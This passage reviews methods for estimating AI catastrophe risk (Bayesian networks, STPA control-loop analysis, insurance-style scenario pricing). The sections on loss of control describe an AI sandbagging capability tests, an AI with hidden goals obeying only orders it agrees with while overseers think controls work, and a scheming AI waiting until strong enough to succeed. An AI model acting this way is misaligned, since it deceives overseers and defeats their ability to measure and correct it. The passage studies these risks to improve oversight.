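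Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their steps, but they start with particular attacks and add up the harm, whereas the threshold method starts with the decision and includes whatever is relevant to it.

Bayesian networks have their own limits. An effect with two yes-or-no causes needs a table with four rows, but one with ten needs 1,024, and experts would have to supply most of the numbers. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't show attackers and defenders responding to each other, as they do in much of cybersecurity.

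### Forty-five pairs

Jackson and colleagues' paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, who listed unsolved problems. One is that the parameters in a risk model may depend on each other. A model with 10 parameters has 45 pairs that could be related, but most models assume that none are. This assumption is hard to believe for AI, because a system that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at hiding it.

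More criminals will try an attack if it is more likely to work, an obvious link that Murray and colleagues admit they ignore. The earlier example shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weak or strong. If it is weak, there are 20 attempts a year and the last step has a 0.1 chance of success, so the expected loss is $10 million. If it is strong, there are 60 attempts and the last step has a 0.5 chance, so the expected loss is $150 million. The average is $80 million. Averaging the attempts (40) and the probabilities (0.3) separately before multiplying gives only $60 million.

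Adding every link to the model isn't a good solution either, since each link needs a number, and those numbers may be even less certain than the ones they are meant to correct. Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong reason to keep models small.

Coverage is a worse problem for anyone who wants to use these models to show that an AI system is safe. Risk modellers can include a "leak" term for all the routes to the harm that the model omits. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, so in their model an attack can't succeed by a route they left out. The students and mechanics who judged incomplete fault trees, by contrast, gave some probability to missing causes.

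The experts at the workshop suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is still useful for choosing between defences, but it can let a company pass a risk limit that it actually exceeds. For example, if the limit is 5% and the modelled routes add up to 3% but cover only half of the risk, the real figure is about 6%.

The third problem is that researchers can't validate a whole model of AI catastrophe against past cases, as insurers can with flood models. They can, however, test parts of it. In the extortion example, they could give 100 people an AI model, give another 100 only ordinary tools, and ask everyone to attempt the last step on a test network. If the estimates are right, about 30 people in the first group and 10 in the second should succeed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The trial wouldn't show how many criminals would make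 the attempt, or how quickly real companies would react.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Two models might put the yearly damage at $30 million and $300 million but agree on which of three defences would help most, which could be enough for someone choosing a defence. The agreement would be weaker evidence if the same people had built both models and left out the same routes to harm. A company that wants to release a product also has an interest in a low estimate. Some of the experts at the workshop wanted companies to produce the first version and outsiders to challenge it. Jackson and colleagues add that no organisation should both advise a company and audit it.

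### When the AI system is the danger

Murray and colleagues believe their method could also work for loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. The third step, estimating the harm without AI, would be hard to apply to loss of control. Criminals were attacking hospitals long before they had language models, so researchers can estimate the harm from cyberattacks without AI and then estimate how much AI adds. Loss of control has no such baseline because it can't happen without AI, so experts would have to estimate the whole risk instead of an increase.

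An AI system with hidden aims could also deliberately do badly on the capability tests used in the fourth step, which researchers call sandbagging. Every estimate based on those tests would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if a risk model included the chance that tests understate a system's abilities, through sandbagging or a lack of effort by the testers, that chance would affect the result more than anything else in the model. For alignment failure, better benchmarks may therefore not help much unless researchers can also tell whether a system is sandbagging.

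System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is another safety engineering technique that doesn't depend on numbers. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to people overseeing an AI system. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid, then draws the control loop, showing who gives the orders, how the orders reach the AI system, and how the overseers find out what it is doing. Next, the analyst asks how each order could be unsafe. The overseers might fail to give it when they should, give it when they shouldn't, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out why each of these might happen.

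For a shutdown order, a fault tree might include a broken off switch. An analyst using STPA would also consider an overseer who never presses a working switch because the reports look normal, or who presses it after ten minutes when the system needed only ten seconds to cause harm. One of Barrett and colleagues' examples is close to the hidden-aims story. The AI system has different goals from the ones its designers intended, and it obeys only orders that don't conflict with its own goals. Everyone may think the controls are working because the overseers haven't yet given an order it would refuse.

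This analysis gives no probability for any of these failures, but it can find branches that a risk model might leave out. Barrett and colleagues cite a study in which STPA found causes that less structured methods could miss. They don't try to solve alignment, and their detailed work covers one simple arrangement in which people oversee an AI system in use. It leaves out interacting AI agents and self-improving systems, which are central to *AI 2027* and to the British Take-Off scenario. They also leave open whether the method can deal with superintelligence. They suggest that designers who can't draw a workable control loop for a system might at least learn that they shouldn't build it.

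### Putting a price on disasters that haven't happened

Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeated process, meant to keep filling in missing scenarios, in which one group writes catastrophes and insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and losses. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. In each round of "dark speculation", a new story moves one catastrophe from the unimagined to the imagined. After the underwriters estimate its probability and losses, the organisers combine these estimates with the earlier ones, publish them with the story, and start another round.

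In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars during the morning rush. About 5,000 people travel in those cars before the authorities close the subway.

Carpenter and colleagues use a simple model to argue that analysts who rely on past events will underestimate the danger. Suppose underwriters imagine an attack that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of $20 billion, so the expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst who takes no part in the exercise might have a 25% chance of thinking of the attack. On average, that analyst would leave out 75% of the expected loss, or $150 million a year.

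This conclusion depends on the underwriters being roughly right. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be only $2 million a year, and an analyst who ignored the attack would be much closer to the truth than one who used the underwriters' $200 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes about the size of the loss, but their main calculation assumes that these average out to zero. Random mistakes would do so over many rounds, but a mistake shared by all the underwriters would stay in the total however many stories they priced. Carpenter and colleagues consider one such case, in which anxious underwriters exaggerate a danger so much that a regulator bans or delays an AI system without good reason. They find this more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance the exaggeration.

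Their main protection is to keep the underwriters independent of the writers, so that the underwriters can treat a frightening story with suspicion. This should help, because the underwriters have no reason to defend a story they didn't invent. But reading the story may still raise their estimates, as it did for the forecasters in Istanbul, who hadn't written the story about Poland either.

The underwriters could be pricing either the exact story or every attack of the same general kind. The chance that a terrorist will attack those particular subway lines on that particular morning is practically zero, and adding up thousands of such stories would still give a tiny total. Pricing every attack of the same kind gives a meaningful total, but the organisers then have to make sure that no two stories are variations on the same attack, or they will count it twice. Murray and colleagues face the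 same difficulty when they use a few scenarios to represent all cyberattacks. In both methods, somebody has to judge how much of the danger each story represents, and that judgement can change the answer more than any estimate within the story.

To price an unprecedented event, underwriters must estimate both the losses it would cause and how often it would happen, and they may have a basis for one estimate but not the other. No one has set off a radioactive car bomb like the one in the American terrorism insurance exercise, but insurers know which buildings and workers they cover in that part of Atlanta, so they can make a sensible estimate of the losses. The exercise mainly covered those losses, so it illustrates the easier part of the task and provides little evidence about the harder part, estimating how often such an attack would happen. For the subway scenario, underwriters could at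 least start from the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. They have no similar starting point for estimating either the losses from an AI takeover or how often one would happen.

Their model is particularly weak for AI systems with hidden aims. It assumes that catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, whatever has happened before. They suggest that this may suit a scheming AI system, since it would avoid giving any sign of when it was about to act. But such a system would also have reason to wait until it was powerful enough to succeed. The yearly risk could then stay close to zero for a long time and rise steeply within months, so a rate underwriters had estimated for today's systems would be a poor guide to the next generation.

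The stories can be useful even if the prices are unreliable. Carpenter and colleagues ask their writers to include moments when somebody could have changed the outcome. One such moment in the subway story is when the terrorist asks the AI system for a poison that is cheap to make. If the company monitored for such requests and alerted the security services, the services could check laboratories for missing supplies or warn transport staff. A government could run a drill to see whether the warning would arrive in time, without first agreeing on how likely the attack is.
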